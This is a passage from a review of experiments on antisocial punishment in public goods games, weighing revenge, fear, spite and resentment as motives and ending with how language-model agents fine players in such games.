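But the malicious players often fined free riders too, while sparing people in the middle. Kuběna and colleagues favour an explanation based on envy, in which people most want to hurt those least like them, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fit the fines on fellow free riders. Some players may have fined free riders for one reason and the most generous for another.

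Kuběna and colleagues say that revenge on suspected punishers also remains possible. They describe players as rematched after every round but also report results for ten separate groups of twelve, which suggests that the same people stayed together and only their labels changed. If so, a player who fined the top contributor had a reasonable chance of fining the person who had fined them.

### Self-image and reputation

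People who gave little may worry about how they look to themselves or to others. Their self-image can suffer even if nobody else knows what they gave, because they always know it themselves. Their reputation is at risk only if someone can link the contribution to them and might treat them differently because of it.

Players in the 2008 experiment were anonymous, so giving nothing couldn't damage anyone's reputation. Moral inferiority and moral confusion can still arise, since both concern what people think of themselves. Anticipated reproach can also arise, but in a weaker form. Contributors don't know whom to blame, but they can still despise whoever gave nothing, and free riders know this includes them. Concern for reputation would persist only as a habit from ordinary life, where other people usually find out what someone did.

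Pleasant and Barclay kept the fines anonymous but let an observer see the contributions, so their result mainly concerns reputation and is weak evidence about the 2008 experiment, where reputation was not at stake. The fines in Prague are more relevant to self-image because players could not trace contributions there either, but Kuběna and colleagues did not measure whether the punishers felt inferior or judged. Minson and Monin measured anticipated reproach but did not let participants pay to fine anyone. It is unclear whether Parks and Stone's students were worried about reputation or self-image. One said, "Next to Person Blue I look like a bad guy," which could refer to either.

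Raihani and Power find support for social comparison in experiments where outsiders impose the fines. Outsiders rarely punish cooperators, and since they can't contribute, a generous player doesn't make them look bad. In *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, outsiders could pay a fixed price to fine any or all of the players, and they fined almost nobody except defectors. But outsiders also have no earlier fines to avenge and no future fines to fear, so the result fits revenge and pre-emptive retaliation just as well as resentment. It counts mainly against the idea that many people will pay to hurt others regardless of who they are.

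A more direct test would change how people feel about themselves without changing anything else. Minson and Monin report that in a later version of the experiment with the rebel, participants who had the chance to affirm their own worth disliked the rebel less. Experimenters could offer the same chance before an anonymous one-shot game. If a threat to self-image leads free riders to fine cooperators, free riders who have just affirmed their own worth should fine them less.

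Outside the laboratory, people usually know who gave what, so threats to reputation are probably more common than in the 2008 experiment. But people often also know who punished. Pleasant and Barclay point out that attacking a cooperator can make the attacker look bad, and they expect people to do it subtly or indirectly.

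## Other reasons that look like hostility to cooperators

Someone can fine a cooperator without being hostile to cooperators. The punisher may be enforcing a rule about how much people should give, trying to get the target to give more, or making a mistake. Researchers need to rule out these explanations before they attribute a fine to revenge, pre-emptive retaliation, spite or resentment.

### Conformity

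People who dislike unusual behaviour might punish anyone who gives much more or much less than the rest of the group. Irwin and Horne (2013) tested this idea with 310 participants in *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment*. According to Baylor University's *"Big Givers" Get Punished for Being Nonconformists, Baylor Research Shows* (2013), each participant had 100 points, and the computer doubled whatever people gave and divided it equally. Participants believed they were the fifth of six people to give, but the other five were simulated. Contributions averaged about 50 points, but the last giver gave either 10 or 90. Participants could then pay one point to take three from someone else.

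Irwin and Horne found that a descriptive norm (a pattern in what people usually do) encouraged participants to punish the generous giver but not the stingy one. Someone who gave 90 points instead of 50 earned each group member about 13 extra points, so the punishers were paying to hurt someone who had just increased their earnings.

A simple dislike of deviation should have affected both kinds of giver. Perhaps people punish free riders whatever the norm is, so the norm adds little. But resentment could also produce the one-sided result, since a participant who gave 50 looks decent until somebody gives 90. Irwin himself told Baylor University that the generous giver may have made the others look or feel bad. Resentment could also explain why some students in Parks and Stone's study complained that a generous member was too different.

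*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports a stronger test. In two studies, with 544 and 495 people, participants played 25 prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different simulated partner. They knew in advance whether most partners would cooperate or defect, and the majority was 60%. If people punish whatever is unusual, defectors should fine cooperators more when most partners defect, but in both studies defectors fined them less.

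Retaliation could explain why defectors in the first study punished cooperators more when cooperation was common. Cooperating partners always fined a participant who defected, so defectors had more fines to avenge and to fear when more partners cooperated. In the second study partners couldn't fine anyone, but the same pattern appeared (p = 0.027). The paper suggests that defecting is more embarrassing when most people cooperate, which would be a form of do-gooder derogation. The effects were small, though, and a 60% majority may be too slim to feel like a norm. Conformity may also matter more in larger groups.

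People in both studies fined defectors more when defectors were in the minority, as conformity predicts. But the cost of fining can produce the same pattern in group experiments. If each fine costs one token, punishing the odd one out costs one token and punishing the other three costs three. In *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, observers paid the same price however many players they fined. They punished 36% of defectors, whether one player or three had defected. They fined 2% of cooperators when cooperators were common and 1% when they were rare.

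### Enforcing a harmful rule

People may also enforce a rule about giving when giving does the group no good. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that each of the four members received only 0.25 or 0.2 units for every unit contributed. At 0.25, the group gets back what the giver put in. At 0.2, it loses a fifth of every contribution, so the group does best when nobody gives.

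Players fined low contributors anyway. People who gave less than the others' average received more than three times as much punishment as those who gave more. When giving was useless, contributions averaged 5.6 units with punishment and 1.6 without it. When giving was harmful, they averaged 3.4 with punishment and 0.7 without it.

Abbink and colleagues then asked 115 other people to judge how appropriate each possible contribution was in the harmful version, and paid them for matching the most common answer. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Players in the first experiment therefore probably thought they were upholding a decent standard when they punished the people whose choices were best for the group, so inferring their motives from the damage would be badly misleading.

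Abbink and colleagues also raise the possibility that players punish for a selfish reason, using fines to extort contributions. Even in the harmful version, each unit a player gives is worth 0.2 units to every other player, so players might gain from making others give. The researchers also say they cannot tell a social norm from a moral conviction that people would hold whatever others thought.

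Their results do little to explain why generous players are fined in the standard game. A norm could explain those fines only if people thought that someone can give too much, but the people who judged the contributions generally approved of high ones.

### Pushing cooperators to give more

A fine meant to encourage a cooperator to give more can pay for itself. In the 2008 game, the punisher gets 0.4 tokens for each extra token the target gives, so a fine that costs the punisher one token breaks even if the target gives 2.5 more tokens in total over the remaining rounds.

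Herrmann and colleagues found that in most cities antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose. They noted that this is consistent with people punishing others to encourage them to give more. Someone who gave 12 can raise their contribution by more than someone who gave 18.

However, the pattern only weakly supports the encouragement explanation. Groups with high contributions tend to be more peaceful, so people who give 18 may receive few fines because their partners are friendlier. A vengeful or spiteful player may also feel worse about fining somebody very generous.

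Fines on people who gave all 20 tokens are more informative, because those people cannot give any more. If players fined others only to encourage them to give more, nobody would fine these people. But Andrews found that players did fine them, so those fines need some other explanation.

Someone who wants everybody to give more should also start by fining the people who give least. Kuběna and colleagues checked this for the 25 players they had classed as malicious, each of whom played six rounds with fines. In those 150 cases, a player fined somebody who gave the median or more and also fined everyone who gave less than the median only 5 times. They conclude that these punishers were almost certainly not trying to raise contributions. That is a little too strong, because in a group of twelve, a player who consistently used fines to encourage giving might have to pay for six or more in a single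 round, and few people would want to.

Antisocial fines don't seem to encourage people to give more, either. In Fu and Putterman's estimates, people gave slightly less after one. Players may not have known this, since each saw only a few rounds and could not tell who else had fined the same person.

### Mistakes and unpredictable fines

Random mistakes can produce a lot of antisocial punishment. When two players give different amounts, only one of the two possible fines between them is antisocial, but when they give the same amount, both are. In the decisions that Herrmann and colleagues analysed, the target had given at least as much as the potential punisher about 70% of the time. A player who punished at random would therefore look like a committed antisocial punisher. This applies both to mistakes by bored students and to errors by software that misreads a language model's answers.

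But mistakes could explain the differences between cities only if students in Muscat were far more careless than students in Boston. Random mistakes also can't explain why the highest contributors in Kuběna and colleagues' groups of twelve received more penalty points than those just below them. The two studies of prisoner's dilemmas estimated a background rate of punishment from rounds in which both players had cooperated, so neither had a grievance. When cooperation was common, defectors punished cooperators more than this rate would explain.

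Uncertainty about how much a fine will take from its target can change whom people punish. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) had 320 people from 41 countries play an online public goods game in groups of four that changed every round. In the ordinary version, each unit spent on a fine took three units from the target. In the noisiest version, it took a random amount between zero and six, with the same average of three.

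Average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 units in the ordinary version to 0.93 in the noisiest one (p = 0.013). Players also became less likely to fine those who gave far less than they did. The share of players who gave at least eight of their ten units fell from 62% to 31%, and average earnings per round fell from 10.1 units to 5.6.

The noise affected how much a fine removed but not whom it hit, so the additional fines on cooperators were deliberate. The participants need not have been any nastier, though someone who saw only the fines would conclude that the noisy version had attracted more malicious people. Suppose two free riders each receive a one-unit fine, and one loses nothing while the other loses six units. The first has no reason to change. The second may feel that the penalty was disproportionate and take it out on the next group, even though whoever imposed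 the fine expected it to remove three units.

Salahshour and colleagues suggest that undeserved losses cause anger, which leads to more undeserved losses, but they did not design the experiment to test this. In their statistical analysis, players who received more punishment in one round punished more in the next, but they increased their fines on lower contributors by about as much as their fines on equals and higher contributors. Noise was still clearly linked to antisocial punishment after the analysis controlled for this, so ordinary revenge doesn't seem to explain the link. Anger at bad luck still could, because the analysis used the amount that others had spent on punishing a player, not the amount the player had actually lost.

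### When the smallest contribution counts

If antisocial punishment came from a fixed wish to hurt people, it should persist when the payoffs from the shared project change. Fatas and Mateu compared two payoff rules in an experiment with 116 students in Valencia. Everyone had 50 units per round and played in a fixed group of four, for 20 rounds without fines and then 20 in which a player could spend one unit to take three from another member. The instructions for the two games differed in only one line. In the standard game, each unit contributed paid half a unit to every member. In the weakest-link game, every member received twice the smallest contribution in the group.

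Suppose three players give 50 units and the fourth gives 10. In the standard game, the low contributor earns 120 and the others earn 80 each. Everyone would have earned 100 if all four had given 50, so the low contributor gains 20 units at the others' expense. In the weakest-link game, the low contributor earns 60 and the others earn 20 each, so the low contributor earns 40 units less than by also giving 50. People who give little in the weakest-link game are therefore more likely to be cautious than greedy.

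When fines were available, players punished someone who had given more than they had in 32.9% of cases in the standard game and 7.6% in the weakest-link game. They punished lower contributors in 47.6% of cases in the standard game and 34.2% in the weakest-link game, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shared project reached about 60% of its maximum in the standard game and 83% in the weakest-link game.

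Revenge and pre-emptive retaliation both depend on fines that the punisher has received or expects. Low contributors faced a somewhat lower risk of being fined in the weakest-link game, so if these motives were the cause, antisocial punishment might have fallen by about a quarter, but it fell by more than three quarters. Revenge could still explain the larger fall if people take less offence at a fine when contributing more would also benefit them. In this game, the lowest contributor gets back two units for each extra unit given, until somebody else's contribution becomes the smallest.

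Spite doesn't predict a fall, because a fine destroys just as much money in both games. Nor does the wish to be ahead, because the low contributor in the example leads the others by 40 units in both. Spiteful players in the weakest-link game could also hurt others by contributing little, which cost them less than fines for the same damage. A player who gives 10 when everyone else gives 50 loses 40 units and costs the other three a total of 240, or six units for each one given up. But the smallest contribution averaged 83% of what players had, so hardly anyone can have done this.

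Do-gooder derogation could predict either a rise or a fall in punishment. A cautious player has less to be ashamed of than a greedy one, and a contribution above the group's smallest helps nobody, so it may look more foolish than noble. But the low contributor has also let the whole group down. The motive of encouraging people to give more predicts the fall most clearly, because there is no point in urging them on when they already give more than the group's smallest contribution.

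The experiment covered one city and 29 groups, and small differences in hostility can grow when the same people play together for 20 rounds. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the view that most antisocial punishers in Southern Europe simply like to do harm.

### Treating strangers as outsiders

People may also accept a fine from someone in their own group but retaliate against an outsider for the same fine. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the differences between cities. In societies that psychologists call collectivist, many dealings take place within close networks of family and friends, so students there may be more likely to see strangers in a laboratory as outsiders. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, likewise suggest that people are less likely to punish cooperators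 they see as part of their own group.

This explanation concerns whom people are willing to hurt, so it would work alongside revenge or spite rather than replace them. It also has to account for why punishment of free riders differed so little between cities. If people in collectivist societies were harsher towards strangers in general, they should have punished free riders more too.

The main evidence is a correlation between collectivism and antisocial punishment across just 15 countries. Chengdu fits this pattern poorly, because China usually scores as strongly collectivist, yet antisocial punishment was lower in Chengdu than in Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen.

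A more basic weakness of the 2008 study is that the participants in every city were mostly strangers to one another. Nobody played with people they clearly regarded as their own group, so the data can't be used to compare insiders with outsiders. An experimenter could make that comparison within one city by grouping some students with friends or classmates and others with strangers, while keeping all contributions and fines anonymous.

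## Telling the motives apart

Three of the four motives depend on something an experimenter can remove. Revenge requires an earlier fine, pre-emptive retaliation requires an expected fine, and do-gooder derogation requires a target who chose to be generous. Spite requires none of these, so researchers mostly identify it by ruling out the others.

### What each motive predicts

The table shows how fines on high contributors should change when an experimenter alters one feature of the standard game, assuming every punisher has only one motive.

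| Change to the game | Revenge | Pre-emptive retaliation | Spite | Do-gooder derogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has punished anyone yet | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| The target can no longer punish | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| The ratio moves from 1:3 to 1:1 | Fewer | Fewer | Stop, unless the spite weight is above 1 | Fewer |
| Chance sets the other players' contributions | Continue, but no longer single out high contributors | Continue, but no longer single out high contributors | Continue | Stop |
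| Nobody can see the punisher's low contribution | Continue | Fewer | Continue | Fewer, or no change |

The prediction in the second row depends on the target having been able to punish in earlier rounds and having just lost that ability. If the target had never been able to punish, there would be no fine from that person to avenge, and revenge would disappear along with pre-emptive retaliation.

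When a computer sets contributions at random, vengeful and fearful players can't use them to guess who punishes free riders, because someone assigned to give 20 tokens is no more likely to punish free riders than anyone else.

Hiding the punisher's contribution from the others should reduce punishment by free riders who fear other people's contempt, but not by those whose self-image is hurt. The experimenter would also have to delay the payout from the project, because it would reveal the total, and the others could use that to work out the hidden contribution.

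Revenge and pre-emptive retaliation lead to the same predictions when the price of punishing rises or when chance sets the contributions. Spite and do-gooder derogation lead to the same predictions when nobody has punished yet or when the target can't punish. No single change separates all four motives, but combining three changes nearly does. In a one-shot game where targets can't punish and chance sets the contributions, any remaining fines on high contributors must come from spite or mistakes.

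Claessens and colleagues came close to this combination in their one-shot theft games. The target couldn't strike back, and in one game a computer decided whether the target stole. Some participants fined targets who had taken nothing, and these fines were no less common at a 1:1 ratio, where a fine cost the punisher as much as the target. The wish to be ahead therefore can't be the whole explanation.

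### A regression that separates the motives

Most of the data come from repeated games in which nobody made these changes. Researchers can still try to separate the motives statistically, by looking at every occasion on which player i could have fined a player j who gave at least as much:

fine = a + b₁ × received + b₂ × expected + b₃ × gap + error.

Here "fine" is the number of tokens i spends to punish j. "Received" is the number of punishment points i received in the previous round, "expected" is the number i expects from j in this round, and "gap" is how many more tokens j gave than i did.

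The coefficient b₁ measures revenge, as the extra amount i spends for each point i was fined last round when the expected fine and the gap stay the same. In the same way, b₂ measures pre-emptive retaliation, and b₃ measures how much more i spends for each extra token j gave, which is the pattern do-gooder derogation predicts. The constant a is what i spends on someone who gave the same amount, when i has received no fine and expects none. It is the best indicator of spite, although it also includes mistakes. Each person should have their own constant, so that someone who fines people in every round doesn't look vengeful.

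Anonymous revenge falls mainly on high contributors, so the regression also needs a term for received × gap. Without it, b₃ will include some revenge as well as resentment.

Leaving out the expected fine would distort the results more. Suppose b₁ is 0.10 and b₂ is 0.30, and each point received last round leads i to expect 0.5 more points from j. A regression without expectations would put the effect of past fines at 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.25. The researcher would attribute all of this to revenge, when more than half of it came from the fine i expected. The 2008 regression by Herrmann and colleagues has this weakness.

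Researchers can't solve the problem by calculating expectations from past fines, because that would add no new information. They have to ask players what they expect or change those expectations. Players who are asked after choosing their fines, as Cheung's were, may give answers that justify their choices, while players who are asked beforehand may start to worry about a danger they had not considered. A cleaner method is to announce, for a random half of the pairs in each round, that j can't fine i. The fines i expects from j then drop to zero in those pairs, regardless of i's past or character, so any difference in i's fines between the two halves reflects pre-emptive retaliation.

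In the standard game, a player who gave ten tokens more than i has earned exactly ten tokens less. Researchers therefore can't use b₃, the coefficient on the gap in contributions, to distinguish resentment of generosity from pleasure in extending a lead over someone who is behind, however much data they have. Experimenters could break the link between contributions and earnings by paying some players a random bonus after they contribute.

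Studies of how people punish cheats face a similar difficulty, because the victims usually lose money and fall behind at the same time. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment by Raihani and McAuliffe in which one player could steal from another. The victim always lost the same amount, but the gap between the two players varied.

### One total with five explanations

In this invented example, four players have the payoffs of the 2008 experiment, but they learn after each round who fined them. In every round, A and D give 2 tokens, C gives 12 and B gives 20. C assigns A and D two punishment points each in round one and three each in round two. B and D never fine anyone. Before round three, the experimenter announces that only A can punish in that round.

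A spends nine tokens on punishment over the three rounds. The table shows five ways in which A might spend them.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Likeliest motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 on C | 5 on C | Revenge |
| 4 on B | 5 on C | Nothing | Pre-emptive retaliation |
| 3 on B | 3 on B | 3 on B | Do-gooder derogation |
| 3 on D | 3 on D | 3 on D | Wish to be ahead |
| 1 each on B, C and D | 1 each on B, C and D | 1 each on B, C and D | Spite towards everyone |

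All nine tokens count as antisocial punishment in every case, since B and C gave more than A and D gave the same.

If A is vengeful, A fines nobody until C has fined A, then fines only C, even in round three, when C can no longer retaliate. If A is fearful, A first fines B, the player most likely to punish, then switches to C after round one and stops in round three, when nobody can retaliate. Round two alone would not separate revenge from fear, because A fines C in both cases.

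If A fines B in every round, B's generosity is the most likely reason, because B has never punished anybody. If A wants to finish with the most tokens, fining D makes the most sense, because A and D are tied at 32.4 tokens before any punishment, while C has 22.4 and B has 14.4.

Anonymous fines would make the motives harder to tell apart, because a vengeful player would suspect B, who gave the most, and might spend all nine tokens on B in rounds two and three. Only the lack of a fine in round one would suggest that the motive was not resentment. Kuběna and colleagues likewise separate why people punish antisocially from why they target the most generous players, and the second question can't be answered from a total.

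### Offering insurance against fines

In *Punishment Without Crime*, Belianin (2013) tried to separate fear from competitiveness by giving players another way to protect themselves. The participants were 320 students in Moscow, Perm and Tomsk. They played one round without fines and one with fines, so nobody had an earlier fine to avenge.

About half of the players could take one unit from someone at a cost of 0.1 units. After choosing their fines, these players received an unexpected offer of insurance against fines from any member of their group. They could buy it with new money at 0.2 per unit of protection, or cancel fines they had just chosen and use that money to buy protection at 0.1 per unit. They then decided whether the money they took from a target should be destroyed or go to the other two players.

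Players who punished only out of fear should give up the fine and take the insurance, while those who wanted to be ahead should keep the fine and have the money destroyed, because passing it on would help two rivals.

Players imposed 278 fines in the experiment, 78 of them on people who had given more than the punisher. At the low price, players bought insurance alongside 40 of the 46 fines on higher contributors and 68 of the 110 fines on lower contributors. About three quarters of those who had fined higher contributors moved money from fines to insurance. This suggests fear, but insurance cost half as much for players who gave up a fine, so a spiteful player who also wanted protection might have done the same. Players chose to destroy the money after 59% of fines on higher contributors and 48% of fines on lower ones, which is weak evidence of competitiveness.

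Belianin then fitted a statistical model that sorts fines into two hidden classes. It attributed 47 of 64 fines on higher contributors to pre-emption and 17 to competitiveness. For fines on lower contributors, it attributed 131 to pre-emption and 26 to anger at how little the target had given.

Elsewhere, though, Belianin writes that competitiveness accounts for 82% of the fines on higher contributors. He seems to have mixed up the labels. Fines in the 82% class average about 2.8 units, close to the 2.6 units for the fines he later calls pre-emptive. The fines he later calls competitive were all at the maximum of 10.

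A bigger problem is that the model contains no measure of fear. It assumes that players expect each target to fine them exactly as much as they fine that target, and it treats whatever contributions don't explain as pre-emption. In effect, it separated small fines from very large ones. The players who imposed the largest fines on higher contributors also bought the most insurance, and over 85% of them were willing to trade their fines for it. This behavior fits fear at least as well as it fits competitiveness.

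### Punishment that the target never discovers

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people would pay to punish someone who would never find out. In Zurich, 111 men each played 54 one-shot games as the punisher. In each game, the punisher and a bystander each entrusted 5 Swiss francs to a third person, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number between two and six. The trustee returned 0%, 25% or 50% of one person's money, and a computer decided how much the other person got back. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend them to take twice as much from the trustee.

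The trustee learned about the punishment in the open games but not in the hidden games, where they couldn't work it out from the final payment without knowing the multiplier or the computer's decision. In the control games, the computer chose both returns, so the trustee was not responsible for either.

Someone who just wants to teach a lesson should punish unfair trustees more than fair ones only in the open games. Someone who wants unfair trustees to suffer should also do so in the hidden games. Someone who cares only about how much money each person has should do so even when the computer made the choice.

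The men punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning half, even in the hidden games. They punished more when the trustee would know, and less when the computer had chosen the amount returned. Many people will therefore pay for retribution that can't change anyone's behaviour. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reports a consistent result from a later one-shot public goods game. Its 203 participants did not punish more when they knew they would hear whether the others regretted their contributions.

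A few of the men in Zurich punished trustees who had returned half of the money, and they spent about as much on punishment in the hidden games as in the open ones. Crockett and colleagues suggest that these men wanted to do damage rather than send a message. Trustees couldn't punish anyone, so the men can't have been avenging an earlier fine or trying to prevent a future one.

Besides spite, dislike of being behind remains a possible explanation for these fines. If the multiplier was four, a trustee who returned half of the punisher's money still had at least 20 francs, while the punisher had 15. There were also so few of these fines that a difference between the open and hidden games could easily have gone undetected.

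### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

After the games, Crockett and colleagues asked the men why they had punished. On a five-point scale, the men rated deterrence 3.1 on average and retribution 1.8. Those who rated deterrence higher spent more on punishing unfair trustees in the open games than in the hidden ones (correlation 0.42). But the ratings for retribution had almost no relation to how much more the men spent on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to be unfair than when the computer had chosen the return (correlation 0.02).

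People may not realise that they enjoy retribution, or may not want to admit it. Someone reluctant to admit wanting to hurt a cheat has even more reason to hide a wish to hurt a cooperator. The correlation is less precise than a sample of 111 suggests, though. Judging by the p-values, it was calculated from about 45 people, presumably those who had punished, and a true correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with the result.

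Claessens and colleagues found that people had more insight into their own motives. People's stated reasons helped predict several strategies, including punishing to make payoffs equal and punishing to get ahead. But people who said they had meant to punish those who did no harm tended to punish at random, and many of them also said they had decided at random.

In Belianin's experiment, the motives people reported are hard to reconcile with what they did. Of those who fined higher contributors, 43% said they wanted to earn more than their targets and only 9% said they were afraid of losing money. Yet for most of the low-priced fines on higher contributors, the player imposing the fine had also bought insurance.

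### Inferring motives from many choices

If people can't explain their motives reliably, researchers can try to infer them from a long series of choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 73 students choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing points between themselves and another player. All payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 5. In its simplest form, the model gives each option the value

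U = v × own points + w × other's points − α × shortfall − β × lead.

The last two terms measure dislike of being behind and of being ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. A negative w means the chooser dislikes the other person's gains, and a negative β means the chooser enjoys being ahead. The best-fitting version also raises the terms to different powers.

The Bayesian part of the model describes how an observer learns these weights:

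new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the observed choice.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a chooser is spiteful. The chooser could give both players 3 points, but instead takes 3 and leaves the other player with 1. If a spiteful person would do this 80% of the time and anyone else 30% of the time, the probability that the chooser is spiteful rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 40%. A second choice of the same kind would raise it to 64%.

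Stanley and colleagues found that this kind of learning explained people's predictions about others well. They also estimated the choosers' weights from their choices, and found that a third of choosers put a negative weight on the other player's points. They conclude that malice towards strangers is fairly common.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The average weight on the other player's points was only 0.05, compared with 0.68 for the chooser's own. A selfish person with a true weight of zero would get a negative estimate about half the time. Another 11% of choosers seemed to prefer losing points. Stanley and colleagues interpret this as masochism or self-sacrifice, but carelessness is a simpler explanation, since the students were playing for course credit and had eight seconds per choice. The players could also meet again, so some hostile choices may have been revenge for earlier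 ones.

General spite is also hard to separate from the wish to be ahead in this model. Separate terms for being behind and being ahead do not solve this problem in the simple formula, although Stanley and colleagues argue that they do. If v and β rise by 0.1 while w and α fall by 0.1, the value of every option is unchanged. Only the exponents in the full model make it possible to tell the two motives apart from people's choices. When Stanley and colleagues simulated choosers with known characteristics, their estimates of two of the three exponents correlated with the true values at only about 0.4.

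### Several motives in one person

Claessens and colleagues compared each participant's twelve decisions with nine pure strategies. Of the 2,010 participants, 43% never punished, 7% punished only to make payoffs more equal, and 6% punished only to avoid falling behind. Eleven followed the revenge strategy exactly, and six followed one of the two strategies for getting ahead. Nobody consistently punished only those who had done no harm.

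The remaining 41% did not fit any of the strategies. Some may have had mixed motives, and others may have made mistakes. Someone who follows one strategy but makes mistakes in 5% of decisions will match it in all twelve decisions only 54% of the time.

Claessens and colleagues also used a statistical model that allows for such slips. In its results, punishing to get ahead was among the more common strategies, although only two people had followed that strategy exactly. As specified in the paper, the model fits how often people punished in each of the twelve situations, but doesn't use the fact that the same person made all twelve decisions. It is therefore a poor guide to how many people have each motive or more than one motive.

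Motives can also combine in a single fine. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* treats revenge as one of two possible sources of people's anger at cheats, and notes that both can be present at once. Suppose a player has a spite weight of 0.2, and anger about an earlier fine adds 0.2 to the value of each token a particular target loses. At a ratio of 1:3, spending a token on punishment is worth −1 + 3 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 to this player, who therefore punishes. With only one of these motives, it would be worth −0.4, and the player would not punish.

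If a player punishes only when both angry and spiteful, an experimenter who removed the anger would conclude that revenge caused all of the punishment, and one who somehow removed the spite would attribute it all to spite. The punishment can't be divided into a share for each motive, so a regression that simply adds the motives together would be misleading. Researchers would have to vary both motives in the same experiment to discover that the player needs both.

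People can also have a motive to punish that is too weak to make them pay to do it. In the experiment by Claessens and colleagues, 72% of the participants who never punished said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free.

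## What the sanctions of language-model agents show

Experimenters can put a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through the same round twice and change only one fact, because they control every word it receives. They can't do this with a person. Motives should therefore be easier to separate in models than in people, if "motive" means only a stable pattern in how choices respond to circumstances. But most researchers have measured how much models cooperate and punish, and few have changed the circumstances that would separate the motives.

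### Fines on contributors from the first round

The closest replication of the 2008 experiment is Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Four copies of a model played ten rounds with the same payoffs and punishment ratio. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

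In the table, the targeting slope is the extra punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. The retaliation correlation is the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment that player imposed in the next.

| Parameters (billions) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, with punishment | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round one | Retaliation correlation |
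|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

At three of the six model sizes, players who gave more received clearly more punishment. Andrews later reanalysed Herrmann and colleagues' human data and found no such pattern in any of the 16 cities. The largest model mainly fined low contributors, as people do. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions at every model size, but raised them by about 12 tokens in the human results Teo uses for comparison.

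Teo concludes that the models hostile to contributors act by reflex, singling out the most conspicuous contributor before anyone has been punished. This fits the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters but not the one with 7 billion, which fined low contributors in round one and turned against high contributors only later.

### Which motives could produce this pattern

Revenge can't explain the first-round fines, because nobody had anything to avenge. It probably doesn't explain the later fines either, because the prompt that asks for fines, as Teo prints it, contains only the current contributions and the price of a point, not the fines the model received earlier. Teo reads the retaliation correlations as ruling out revenge in later rounds, but without that information the correlation would be near zero even for a model disposed to retaliate. These runs therefore can't show how the same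 models would behave if they were told that someone had fined them.

The same prompt doesn't mention that the other players can punish. A model might infer that they can, but Teo asked the models to predict only contributions, not fines, so the results are not evidence for or against pre-emptive retaliation.

The targeting slope can't detect general spite. A model that gave everyone ten punishment points would have a slope of zero, like a model that never punished. A positive slope also doesn't suggest a wish to earn the most, since the highest contributor has the lowest earnings in the group before punishment.

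The printed prompt doesn't explain that tokens in the pot pay everyone, so a model would have had to work out for itself that a player who put in 14 tokens was being generous. This complicates the do-gooder derogation explanation, which predicts a positive slope and at first seems to fit best.

A more mundane explanation, that the model is just scaling numbers in its prompt, fits equally well. The prompt lists each player's contribution beside their name and then asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each player. If a model assigned everyone half the number beside their name, each player would receive half a point from each of the three others for every token they gave. The targeting slope would then be 1.5, if Teo measured punishment in points. The model with 1.5 billion parameters had a slope of 1.41 in round one.

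Teo calls the slopes a secondary result that needs replication. They come from one older model family, have no margins of error, and changed substantially when Teo relabelled the same sanction as a deduction, a fee or points. The software also recorded a fine of zero whenever it couldn't read an answer. Teo argues that this hardly affects the slopes, but if a quarter of the answers, at random, were recorded as zero, a true slope of 0.8 would appear as 0.6. If answers were harder to read when contributions were low, the false zeros could even create a positive slope.

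### Runs that would decide

The easiest check would be to print how many tokens each player kept instead of how many they gave. The information is the same, but the most generous player now has the smallest number. A model that fines whoever has the largest number would start fining free riders, while one that fines players for being generous would keep fining contributors.

A researcher could combine this with two other changes in a one-round game, where revenge is impossible. To test for fear, the prompt could say either that the target can punish or that it can't. To test for resentment, it could say either that the players chose the contributions or that a computer did. All eight versions should explain what the pot does. The researcher should also record the average fine, since a model might punish everybody.

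Testing for revenge requires a separate experiment in which the prompt describes a previous round. One version would say that someone fined the model in that round, and the other that someone fined a different player by the same amount. A vengeful model should punish more in the first version, while a model that copies the fines it reads about should punish about equally in both.

Researchers usually test for the wish to be ahead by raising the price of punishment. This test may be less informative for models than for people, because some models respond little to price.

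### How models punish bad behaviour

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found this weak response to price when they compared four models with 1,017 people in a one-shot game. One player divided 30 points between themselves and a receiver. An observer with ten points could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a price of zero to nine points.

All four models punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed at about that level as the split became more unequal. People punished less as the price rose, but the models generally responded less to it, and GPT-3.5 even punished more at higher prices. So when a model keeps paying for fines that can't put it ahead, it may simply be ignoring the price.

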